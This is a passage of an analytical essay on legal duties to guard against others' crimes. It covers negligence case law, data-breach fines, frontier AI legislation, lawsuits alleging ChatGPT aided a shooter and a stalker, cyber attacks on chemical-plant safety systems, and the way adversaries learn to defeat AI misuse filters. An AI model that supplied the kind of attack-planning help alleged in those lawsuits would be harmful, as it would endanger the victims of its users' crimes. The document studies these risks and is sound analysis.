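American courts have been more willing to find a duty. In *Kline v 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp* (1970), a tenant in Washington sued her landlord after an intruder attacked and robbed her in a shared hallway. When she moved in, the building had a doorman around the clock. By the time of the attack, the doorman had gone, the front desk was often empty and some entrances were unguarded. Yet crimes against tenants were increasing, and another woman had been attacked in the same hallway two months earlier. The court held that the landlord had to take reasonable steps against predictable crimes in the areas only the landlord controlled. It based the standard of care on the level of security the building had when the tenant first signed her lease.

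The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, summarises American case law in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Under section 19, conduct can be careless if it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of a third party. For example, a driver might leave a car unlocked with the key in the ignition. The Institute treats this as a question of breach, so a claimant may still need to establish a duty separately, such as through the relationship between a landlord and a tenant.

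The judges in these cases asked whether this kind of crime was foreseeable, and they answered from what the defendant knew or should have known, such as the trainees' records or the earlier assault in the hallway. None of them needed a yearly probability of attack. Lord Reid's test does require a rough judgement of how likely a crime is once the defendant has been careless. That likelihood was high when the officers went to bed, but a terrorist attack remains very unlikely at an ordinary theatre with weak doors. If the theatre's duty depended on his test, the theatre would therefore have a good defence. The 2025 Act avoids this by imposing the duty directly.

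Even a high and well-recorded rate of crime may not be enough to establish liability. Lord Reid discussed an open borstal with about 290 trainees and 172 escapes in the previous year. Two trainees, one of whom had already escaped three times, escaped and damaged a man's truck. Lord Reid thought the authorities had to weigh the neighbours' safety against the trainees' rehabilitation. He therefore thought they should be liable only if their failure to deal with the problem was so unreasonable that it breached their statutory duty.

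### How much care is enough

Once there is a duty, the calculation looks more like ALARP. The American judge Learned Hand wrote it as a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge in New York Harbor had broken loose and sunk while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore, where he had been for 21 hours. Hand said that a defendant's liability depends on whether

B < P × L,

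where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. He concluded that the barge's owner should have had somebody on board during working hours.

Most precautions only reduce a risk, so P should be how much the precaution lowers the probability. Hand's formula is then the ALARP calculation with a disproportion factor of 1. For the chemical plant's cut-off valve, the formula would require the owner to spend up to £36,000, compared with £360,000 under a factor of 10. For the cinema, suppose a permanent guard cost £200,000 a year and a fire would destroy £2m of the neighbours' property. Hand's formula would require the guard only if he lowered the yearly chance of a fire by more than 10 percentage points. A factor of 10 would reduce that threshold to one percentage point.

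British courts weigh risk against burden similarly but seldom use numbers. They may also take account of what a defendant can afford. Lord Griffiths relied on *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), in which a landowner failed to put out a burning tree. Lord Wilberforce said in that case that the law should expect less of an occupier who has few resources and did not create the hazard. The Home Office's advice that venues should consider what they can afford is therefore closer to negligence law than to HSE's approach.

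Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the American coast. With radio receivers, their captains would have been warned of the weather. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. HSE takes the same view of industry-wide practice.

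### Judging after the event

A negligence claim normally needs an injury, so the court judges the precautions after they have failed. An employer can break the 1974 Act before anyone is hurt. Under the Act, the burden of proof is on the accused, whereas in negligence the claimant usually has to prove carelessness.

Hindsight can offset some of that advantage to the defendant. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave volunteers the facts about a city deciding whether to pay for a flood precaution. About three-quarters of those who judged the case in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. A majority of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent to refuse. The same bias probably affects judgements about attacks, since a warning sign is much easier to pick out once the attacker is known.

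Attackers who can switch routes create another difficulty, because the claimant must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. In the example of a site with two routes, attackers who find safeguard A in place switch to route B and succeed half the time. Suppose an attacker comes through an unprotected route A and injures a visitor. If success on one route is independent of success on the other, safeguard A had exactly a 50 per cent chance of preventing the injury, so the claim fails the "more likely than not" test. The visitor has a better case if they argue that the owner should have installed both safeguards, because together these had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the attacker. Claimants therefore have a reason to assess precautions as a package.

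### Which missing controls were unreasonable

Data theft offers many more examples, because criminals break into computer systems constantly and regulators publish their reasons for blaming the victims.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the hackers stole card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6m in fraud. It also alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers as readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords, left out firewalls at critical points and failed to look for malware used in an earlier attack. In *FTC v Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the case proceed. Wyndham objected that it was a victim of crime, but the court replied that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even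 if somebody else is the more immediate cause. The court described the legal test as a cost-benefit analysis that includes the probability and size of the harm to consumers and the cost of stronger security. Wyndham later settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The FTC had less success against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out the order because it did not specify what the company had to do and was too vague for a judge to enforce. The court was willing to assume that careless security could be unlawful. Its objection is a problem for any regulator that wants a standard flexible enough to keep up with hackers and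 specific enough to enforce by court order.

*Dittman v UPMC* (2018) was an ordinary negligence claim. Thieves took the bank details, tax records and social security numbers of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania health company, and used some of them to claim false tax refunds. The employees alleged that the company had not encrypted the data or used adequate firewalls and authentication. Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer that requires its staff to provide such data and stores it on an internet-connected computer must take reasonable care to protect it. The thieves' crime did not remove the duty because the company's conduct had created the opportunity. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the company had been careless.

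Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires organisations to have security "appropriate to the risk", whether or not any data has been stolen. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature of their data processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The article gives encryption and regular testing as examples of suitable measures and has no gross disproportion test. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. However, the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate, which puts it in a position more like an employer's under the 1974 Act than a defendant's in an ordinary negligence claim.

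The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined several organisations in 2025 for weak security before an attack:

| Organisation | Penalty | How the attackers got in | Main failings |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Advanced, an NHS software supplier | £3.07m | A customer account without multi-factor authentication | Incomplete multi-factor authentication, poor scanning and patching |
| DPP Law, a law firm | £60,000 | Repeated password guesses on a little-used administrator account | No multi-factor authentication on that account |
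| 23andMe, a genetic-testing company | £2.31m | Passwords stolen from other websites | No compulsory multi-factor authentication, weak monitoring |
| Capita, an outsourcing company | £14m | A malicious file on an employee's device | Slow response to an alert, poor control of administrator accounts |
| LastPass UK, a password manager | £1.2m | An employee's laptop, then a senior employee's home computer | One master password for linked personal and business accounts |

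Multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, was missing in three of the five cases. It is cheap and common, so its absence is easy to criticise. At Capita, a system raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against its own target of one hour. The ICO could judge this delay without estimating how often criminals would attack Capita.

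Regulators issued penalties after both simple and sophisticated attacks. Some attackers used routine methods, such as guessing passwords or trying stolen ones. The LastPass hacker combined information from two intrusions and got around the senior employee's multi-factor authentication, and the ICO still issued a penalty. An attacker's skill should matter if it would have defeated reasonable precautions, and the ruling on the Bulgarian tax agency leaves room for that defence. But regulators tend to pursue organisations with obvious gaps, so these penalties provide little guidance on how they would treat a company that had all the usual controls and was breached by an exceptional hacker.

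### Reasonable care in laws on frontier AI

American legislators have tried to impose a similar duty on developers of frontier AI, the most capable models. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from biological weapons and at least $500m in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Because the duty covered "enabling" harm, it extended to crimes committed by a developer's customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by the danger of their uses.

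The law he signed a year later, SB 53, has no general duty of reasonable care. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", but the definition determines what the framework must address. A developer can comply without showing that the remaining risk is reasonable.

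New York followed a similar course. As passed in June 2025, its RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, instead focuses on having developers publish frameworks and report incidents. A victim who wants to hold a developer liable for a customer's crime must therefore rely mainly on ordinary tort law.

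### Crimes allegedly planned with a chatbot

Several victims are now trying to do so. Their cases differ most in how much OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, knew about the user.

An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for planning gun violence, according to a lawsuit described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She then opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. The victims allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and that executives overruled them to protect the company's image. OpenAI denies that public relations affected the decision. Its chief executive,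 Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not reporting the account, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia has also sued, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports.

In a California case, an anonymous woman alleges that OpenAI had even clearer warnings about her former boyfriend. According to her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), an automated system closed the man's account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", but an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. In November the woman told OpenAI that he was stalking her and using ChatGPT to produce humiliating reports about her. The company called what she described "extremely serious and troubling" but,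 she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026. Her claims in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it.

There is less evidence of a warning in the litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. A widow alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busy, how certain guns worked and what kinds of shooting attract attention. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable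 For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of several claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

The reported rulings have not yet settled whether OpenAI owed a duty to the victims of its users' crimes, or breached one. On 13 April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The same day, a federal judge allowed a suit on behalf of a man who had killed his mother and then himself to continue alongside a state suit on behalf of the mother. The dispute was about whether the two suits duplicated each other, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).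 In the litigation over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss and argues that courts in British Columbia should hear the original cases, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product would not necessarily defeat the negligence claims. In 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms were not products for product liability purposes but let negligence claims against their owners continue. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But those cases concerned harm to the platforms' own users, so a shooting victim still has to explain why OpenAI owed a duty to a stranger.

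One possible answer comes from psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a court in November that this standard should not apply to it. OpenAI has a point, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the danger. But OpenAI could have permanently closed the stalker's account without such training, and the woman had already identified herself as his target.

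### Whether developers should be liable for misuse

In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown makes a good case against liability on facts like those in Florida. She points out that each of the gunman's questions could be innocent, since students ask when a building is busy and hunters ask how guns work. He may have asked the questions on different days, between conversations about homework, exercise and dating. Lord Griffiths similarly complained about possibilities that look probable only after the fire.

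Liability could also make chatbots less useful to everyone else. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, describes two people who needed liver transplants after they trusted a published guide to edible mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because the threat of such claims would discourage people from sharing ideas. FIRE expects developers facing broad liability to restrict practical advice first, although it accepts that a chatbot acting as a companion or an agent may need different treatment. Courts do not agree about how far chatbot output counts as speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that the judge in an early case against Character.AI was not persuaded that free speech protected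 the company.

These objections apply mainly to what a chatbot says, and they are much weaker if the developer already knows that a particular user is dangerous. OpenAI's staff decided to restore the stalker's account, and leaving it closed would have cost the company almost nothing. Calling such harm "misuse" doesn't help much either, because under section 19 of the *Restatement*, foreseeable misuse can be what makes the defendant's conduct careless. OpenAI has used the term in its defence to a suit over a teenager's suicide, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). Florida's attorney general wants to go further and make developers pay heavy fines and compensate victims if their chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

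Telling the police is harder to judge than closing an account, because some reports will be wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. An automated system flags 90 of the planners and one in every 10,000 other users, which makes about 10,000 innocent people. Staff review every flagged account. If they correctly identify 90 per cent of the flagged planners and clear 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged, they will report 81 planners and 100 innocent people. At £100 for each review and £10,000 for each report, including the harm to people wrongly reported, the system costs about £2.8m a year.

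At £2m a death, Hand's formula would require the system if it prevented three deaths every two years. With a disproportion factor of 10, preventing one death every seven years would be enough. The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how well the staff can tell a planner from a novelist. It also depends on whether planners learn to disguise their questions or move to another company's model.

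Closing an account also does little if the user can open another one, as the second Tumbler Ridge account illustrates. A court should therefore assess the closure together with other measures, such as looking for new accounts and telling the police.

A duty that depends on what the developer actually knows would also give developers a reason not to look for threats. Littlewoods escaped liability partly because nobody had told it about the intruders, and a developer that never examined its users' conversations could make the same defence. OpenAI is in difficulty over Tumbler Ridge partly because its system detected the danger. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking what the developer should have known, as Lord Reid did with the borstal officers, and by treating a failure to look for obvious threats as a breach in itself. They would then have to decide how much monitoring of private conversations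 is reasonable, given that it would burden every user.

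## Layers of protection under cyber attack at major-hazard sites

Safety regulations already require the operator of a refinery or chemical works to prevent major accidents, including those that hackers cause, so it cannot argue, as an AI developer can, that it had no duty to protect strangers from a customer's crime. But it may not have a believable calculation to show that its safeguards are adequate. Plant engineers justify their safeguards by multiplying together the chances that each one will fail, and an attacker who gets into the plant's network might make them all fail at once.

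### Multiplying the layers

Layers-of-protection analysis is a common way to estimate how often a plant will have a particular serious accident. An engineer chooses a starting event, such as a control fault, and estimates how often it happens. The engineer then lists the layers of protection that could each stop the accident alone, and estimates the probability that each will fail when needed. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by these probabilities gives the estimated frequency of the accident. If that frequency is above the company's target, the plant needs another layer or a more reliable one.

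A protection layer counts only if it works independently of the starting event and of the other layers. For example, if a fault in a control computer starts the event, that computer doesn't count as a layer of protection against it. Most inputs to the analysis are rounded to powers of ten, which is accurate enough for deciding whether to add a layer.

Suppose that a fault in a heater's controls overheats a vessel of flammable liquid once every ten years. An alarm sounds, but operators fail to act on it one time in ten. An automatic interlock should then cut the fuel, and it also fails one time in ten. Last comes a separate safety system that shuts the process down and fails one time in 100. The vessel explodes

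0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year,

or once in 100,000 years.

Suppose all this equipment shares a network. A serious attack reaches the network once a century, and one in ten of these attacks overheats the vessel and disables all three layers. Attacks then cause an explosion 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. This is a hundred times as often as accidents do. Making the safety system's hardware ten times as reliable would lower the combined frequency of explosions by less than 1 per cent.

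The hundredfold increase depends on the attacker starting the overheating as well as disabling the protection. If the attacker only disables the three layers and staff notice after a week, an explosion would also require the heater's controls to fail in that week, so attacks would cause one only about once in 520,000 years. If nobody notices for a year, attacks would cause one about once in 10,000 years. A year is pessimistic but not absurd, since *Cybersecurity* (Purewal, 2018), a presentation by a principal inspector at HSE, put the average time to detect an intruder in a company's office network at months.

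Purewal also pointed out that accidents already result more often from common causes and poor management than from several layers failing separately by chance. A cyber attack can likewise disable several layers at once, as would losing the power supply that the alarm and the cut-off valve shared in the earlier example. But an attacker may also deliberately open the fuel valve while silencing the alarm, a combination that a power cut seldom causes. Butcher (2019), another HSE inspector, adds in the presentation *Cyber Security* that an attack can disrupt the phones, electrical controls and work-permit records that people need in an emergency. An engineer could treat attacks as another common cause of failure, but the usual correction for common causes relies on a measured share of past failures, and no such share exists for attacks.

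### The attack on a safety system in 2017

The safety system matters most in this calculation. In 2017, intruders placed malicious software, known as Triton or Trisis, on the safety system controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system was there to shut the plant down before a dangerous fault became a disaster. For years before the attack, engineers could doubt that anyone would target a safety system.

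The plant shut down in June and again in August, without an explosion or toxic release. Investigators found the software only after the second shutdown. The attack was discovered because the attackers had made a mistake, which caused the controllers to detect a fault and go into their safe state. Staff had left a physical key switch on the controllers in the position that allowed reprogramming. In 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute over the attack. Two years later, American prosecutors announced charges against one of its employees and alleged that the employee had later researched similar refineries in the United States.

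Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells industrial cyber security, bases an invented British example on this case. In the example, one intrusion defeats a furnace's temperature control, alarm and emergency shutdown. Capula calls this a direct parallel to the real event, which overstates the similarity, since the real plant shut down safely. Triton proves that a capable attacker will target a safety system and can get into one, but not how often this will happen or that an attacker who gets in can cause an explosion.

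Even an attack on the safety system alone would be serious. In the heater example, it would leave only the alarm and the interlock as protection, and the vessel would explode at a rate of once in 1,000 years until someone noticed the attack.

### Safety risk and cyber risk

Butcher set out why HSE thought that operators needed a different kind of assessment:

| | Safety risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
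| Causes | Engineers can identify hazards and their causes systematically | The link between threats, weaknesses and hazards is unclear |
| Intent | Engineers can assume no malice and consider hazards one at a time | Malice is central, so several things may fail together |
| Likelihood | Experience gives predictable failure rates | "Likelihood not predictable" |
| Safeguards | Engineers can choose them with some confidence | Their effect is hard to predict |

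He concluded that operators cannot use their existing risk assessments to examine cyber risk, and that they cannot assume their existing safeguards deal with it or that protecting the safety system alone would be enough.

"Not predictable" is a little strong. Ezell and colleagues would reply that an analyst can always state a degree of belief, and past experience rules out some attack rates. Suppose that 500 plants like the one with the heater have run for ten years without an explosion caused by an attack. If the true rate were once in 1,000 years at each plant, the chance of that record would be less than 1 per cent. But a rate of once in 1,700 years would produce the same record about 5 per cent of the time, so the usual statistical cut-off would not reject it. That rate is still about 60 times the accident frequency. The record can therefore exclude the highest estimates without showing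 that attacks matter less than accidents.

This also assumes that the 500 plants are independent of each other and that the rate is constant. If many of them use the same make of controller, one group of attackers could use one piece of software to threaten all of those plants in the same month, after ten years without incident.

### Two legal duties

Regulation 5 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) requires every operator to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and to demonstrate to the regulator that it has done so. Read literally, the phrase sets no limit on cost. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* treats the same words in the earlier regulations as equivalent to reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For the 2015 regulations, HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations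 2015 (COMAH)* applies ALARP to risks to people and "best available technology" to risks to the environment.

COMAH covers attacks as well as accidents. HSE defines cyber security at major-hazard sites as protecting the control and safety systems from both accidental events and deliberate attack. The definition excludes threats to a company's confidential data, which cannot cause a major accident.

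The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS) are meant to keep essential services such as energy running. Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems those services rely on. According to Butcher, almost all the NIS sites that HSE inspects are also major-hazard sites, so the same firewall may have to satisfy both NIS and major-hazard law.

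The two standards could lead to different answers if "proportionate" implies a disproportion factor of 1, as it may in the Home Office's guidance for venues. Purewal's rule for a site with both duties was that the higher of the risks to safety and to the service determines the controls. This rule identifies which systems need the most protection, but not how large a disproportion factor the operator should use.

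The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the NIS Regulations. The Bill would extend them to data centres, to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems and to certain critical suppliers. *OG-0086 is being phased out* (2026), a notice from the safety engineering company exida, still described the Bill as "on its way" in late September 2026, which suggests that it had not become law. The extension to suppliers matters to plants because a vendor's maintenance connection can give direct access to the control system, yet most current legal duties fall on the plant's operator.

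### What the first inspections found

HSE tested its approach between November 2017 and May 2018 on a small group of operators, apparently eight, in industries including refining, chemicals and fuel pipelines. HSE's *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report* found that none had met all of the objectives, and that they still had large gaps to close before the risk would be ALARP.

The most serious failing was in the risk assessments. Most operators had attempted one, but the assessments generally did not consider a major accident. Many managers saw cyber attack only as a threat to the business, or did not see it as a threat at all. Many operators had chosen their safeguards by checking the site against a standard, typically the company's own, and had given no extra protection to the systems that prevent explosions.

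Technical protection was the strongest area. Most operators had separated their control networks from their office networks, though inspectors often found unnecessary connections between the two. Some had installed new equipment running Windows 7, which had about two years of support left. Detection and recovery were much weaker. Most operators kept some kind of backup but had not tested restoring the plant's systems from it, and most had not practised responding to an attack.

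The operators had volunteered, often because they thought they were ahead of their industry, so HSE expected other sites to be worse. It also expected the sector to take many years to manage the risk properly. These results are old, and some of those plants have probably improved. Capula claims that in 2026 many sites had still made little progress, but it has a commercial interest in finding them unprepared.

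### Zones first, then attackers

The inspectors had judged these sites against OG86, guidance that HSE published for its own staff in March 2017 and revised in late 2018. Operators could use it too, or follow another standard that protected them equally well.

*Cyber Security* (Allen, 2022), a conference paper by an engineer at the automation company ABB, explains how an assessment under OG86 works. The operator lists its equipment, divides the network into zones of related systems, and then asks whether an attack on each zone could contribute to a major accident or the loss of an essential service. A zone is "critical" if it protects against these outcomes directly and "relevant" if it does so indirectly. In Allen's example, the control system and the safety system are both critical, while a buffer zone between the plant and the outside network is neither critical nor relevant because firewalls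 separate it from the hazard.

Once the operator has excluded a zone, it no longer considers that zone when choosing safeguards. This is sensible if zones are judged by what they do, but an attacker may care more about which other zones can be reached from them. The case for excluding a zone depends largely on the firewall around it, so the assessment has to include the firewall and the people who maintain it. HSE's trial inspections had found poor control of this kind of boundary.

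The revised guidance replaced likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how exposed a system is and how hard it is to attack. Vulnerability combined with consequences is close to the conditional risk that the Home Office uses for venues. HSE began with modest expectations. Purewal described the aim as simple good practice where the risk was highest. Operators were to put basic controls in place before HSE asked for stronger ones.

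HSE has since chosen a more demanding benchmark. *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (Evans and Buttrick, 2025), a keynote given by two HSE principal inspectors to a conference of engineers in October 2025, describes the move as "a change in regulatory benchmark". Capula says the change starts on 1 April 2026 and applies to "Tier 1" sites that need enhanced protection. HSE's web page on the subject still presented OG86 in January 2026, so an operator should confirm the date and scope with its inspector.

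ISA/IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It keeps the division into zones but also asks the operator to set a target security level for each one, according to the attacker that the zone must resist:

| Security level | Methods | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
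| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to industrial systems | High |

The target works much like a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a defence must withstand. The Triton attackers would belong at level 3 or 4.

Engineers rate safety functions on a different scale, the safety integrity level. A function at safety integrity level 2 fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times, and an engineer can use that figure in the multiplication. Security level 2 has no failure rate; it describes which attackers should be unable to get in, but not how often more capable ones will try.

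Capula says that security levels must align with safety integrity levels. If that means matching the numbers, it could leave systems that guard against severe accidents with too little security. A plant with several other layers of protection needs less from its safety system, so multiplying the layers' failure probabilities may justify a low safety integrity level even where an explosion would kill 100 people. That reasoning fails if an attacker can disable every layer. The security level should therefore depend on the harm an attacker could cause, before the engineer takes any credit for layers on the same network.

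### Security inside the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a plant or system is safe enough to operate. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues developed security-informed safety, in which the analyst checks whether each claim in the safety case would still hold under attack.

One claim about the heater might be that the safety system cuts the fuel when the temperature gets too high. The evidence would be test results, a record of reliable service and a drawing that shows separate wiring. The possibility of an attack raises new questions about each. The test results are good evidence only if the plant still runs the software that the engineers tested. Years of reliable service are weak evidence of how the system would respond to a command it has never received. The drawing may show separate wires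 but omit a laptop that engineers use to program both the interlock and the safety system.

The safety case therefore needs extra claims about things such as the supplier's software and who can change the settings. Some of these claims will weaken as attackers learn more, even if nobody changes the plant. This is more work than adding a separate chapter on security, but that chapter could describe the shared laptop accurately while another still multiplied the two layers' failure probabilities as if the layers were independent.

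Considering both subjects together also reveals conflicts between them. Office computers receive frequent security updates, but a plant may run the same control system for decades, and an update could stop it working. Butcher described the result as a "security limbo", in which plant engineers lacked the skills or inclination to deal with security and IT staff lacked methods that suited a plant.

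Passwords on control-room screens create another conflict. Suppose they delay operators in an emergency, so that staff fail to act on the alarm two times in ten instead of one. That doubles the accident frequency to 2 in 100,000 a year. If the passwords also stop a tenth of the attacks that would cause an explosion, they cut the frequency of those explosions by 10 in 100,000 a year, at the assumed rate of one serious attack a century. On these numbers the passwords are worth having, but they would do more harm than good if serious attacks came less than once in 1,000 years. A structured safety case can set out this choice, but the answer still depends on the likelihood of attack, which HSE considers unpredictable.

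### Starting from the worst consequence

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, a method that puts off estimating the likelihood of an attack for as long as possible. The team using it assumes that a determined attacker with enough resources will eventually get in. They first choose the few events that would do intolerable damage. They then map the equipment, people and suppliers those events depend on, and work out how a skilled attacker could use them to cause the damage. Finally, they look for engineering changes that would break the attacker's path or prevent the damage even if the attack succeeds.

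For the heater, the best change may be very old technology. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in the vessel gets too high, and no message on the network can hold it shut. Suppose that it fails one time in 100 and that an explosion would kill ten people, valued at £20m in total. It could be worth a hundred times as much as another digital safety system that is equally reliable but shares the network:

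| Extra layer | 20-year benefit, accidents only | 20-year benefit, with attacks | Most the operator must spend, with attacks and a factor of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another system on the network | £4,000 | £4,000 | £40,000 |
| Relief valve | £4,000 | £400,000 | £4m |

Layers-of-protection analysis would give both measures the same safeguard credit. The difference appears only when the engineer asks what an attacker could reach.

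A relief valve does not protect against every hazard, and it has to discharge somewhere safe. An attacker who learns about it may also target a tank without one. The team therefore has to consider the plant's worst events together, as with the two routes into one site. This takes a lot of skilled labour, which a large refinery can probably afford more easily than a small chemical works with one dangerous vessel. The method can also encourage an operator to plan only for catastrophes, even though a less skilled attack that kills one person may be much more likely.

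### Whether compliance is enough

There is a good case for letting an operator rely on the standard. HSE usually accepts relevant good practice as a shortcut, and Purewal described OG86 as "one means to demonstrate ALARP". Butcher thought that relatively simple measures could deal with most cyber risk, and the key switch at the Saudi plant supports that view. An inspector can check a switch, a backup or an old account without estimating anything. If every operator had to prove its own attack rate first, many would spend the money on consultants and neglect these simple measures.

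The benchmark also has to mark a legal minimum. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, publishes a framework that it does not expect every organisation to meet in full. After the trial inspections, HSE said it needed a fixed standard for judging who was breaking the law. HSE accepted that enhanced monitoring and penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break into a system, would not be reasonably practicable at many sites.

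OG86 began with the basic controls because HSE wanted something achievable, and Purewal told operators that it was "not the end result". A high-hazard site that met only the basic controls had started on ALARP but could not assume that it had finished. Because the benchmark has since changed, a plant that satisfied its inspector under OG86 may now fall short even if the plant itself has not changed. The law allows for this, since good practice changes with knowledge, but attackers can make a control obsolete much faster than a committee can revise a standard.

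A plant could also meet its target security level in every zone and still lack the relief valve, because ISA/IEC 62443 covers the security of the control system and does not normally require mechanical protection outside it. Suppose the valve costs £500,000 and one serious attack in ten would cause the explosion without it. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would have to install the valve if it expected serious attacks more often than about once in 860 years. With a factor of 1, the threshold would be about once in 80 years. Certification does not help the operator judge whether attacks will be more or less frequent than either threshold.

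Under COMAH the operator must demonstrate that it has taken all measures necessary, so it cannot refuse the valve merely because nobody can predict attacks. It could argue that the true rate is below the threshold, that its defences would stop far more than nine attacks in ten, or that another measure would protect the vessel for less. An operator that has only a certificate of compliance has not yet made any of these arguments.

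## Safeguards that adversaries learn to defeat

Engineers know roughly how long a relief valve will last, but nobody has comparable data for a new firewall or for a filter that stops an AI model from helping criminals. Either may work well until somebody learns how to get past it. The ALARP calculation assumes a constant yearly benefit, so it can greatly overstate the benefit once attackers start learning. Some of the best recent measurements come from safeguards against AI misuse, because developers and governments pay people to defeat them and record how long it takes.

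### Wear and learning

Protection against attackers can disappear in a day without any change to the safeguard. A lock that has resisted burglars for ten years may be nearly useless a week after somebody publishes a way to open it. Everyone who owns that lock loses protection at the same time, because any burglar can use the published method. Valves, by contrast, wear out one at a time, and corrosion at one plant doesn't affect the valves at another.

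How soon adversaries defeat a safeguard depends partly on what it protects. A safeguard's good record may mean only that nobody has tried very hard to defeat it. A filter that lasts for years on a weak AI model could fail within days on a strong one, because the strong model is worth more to criminals.

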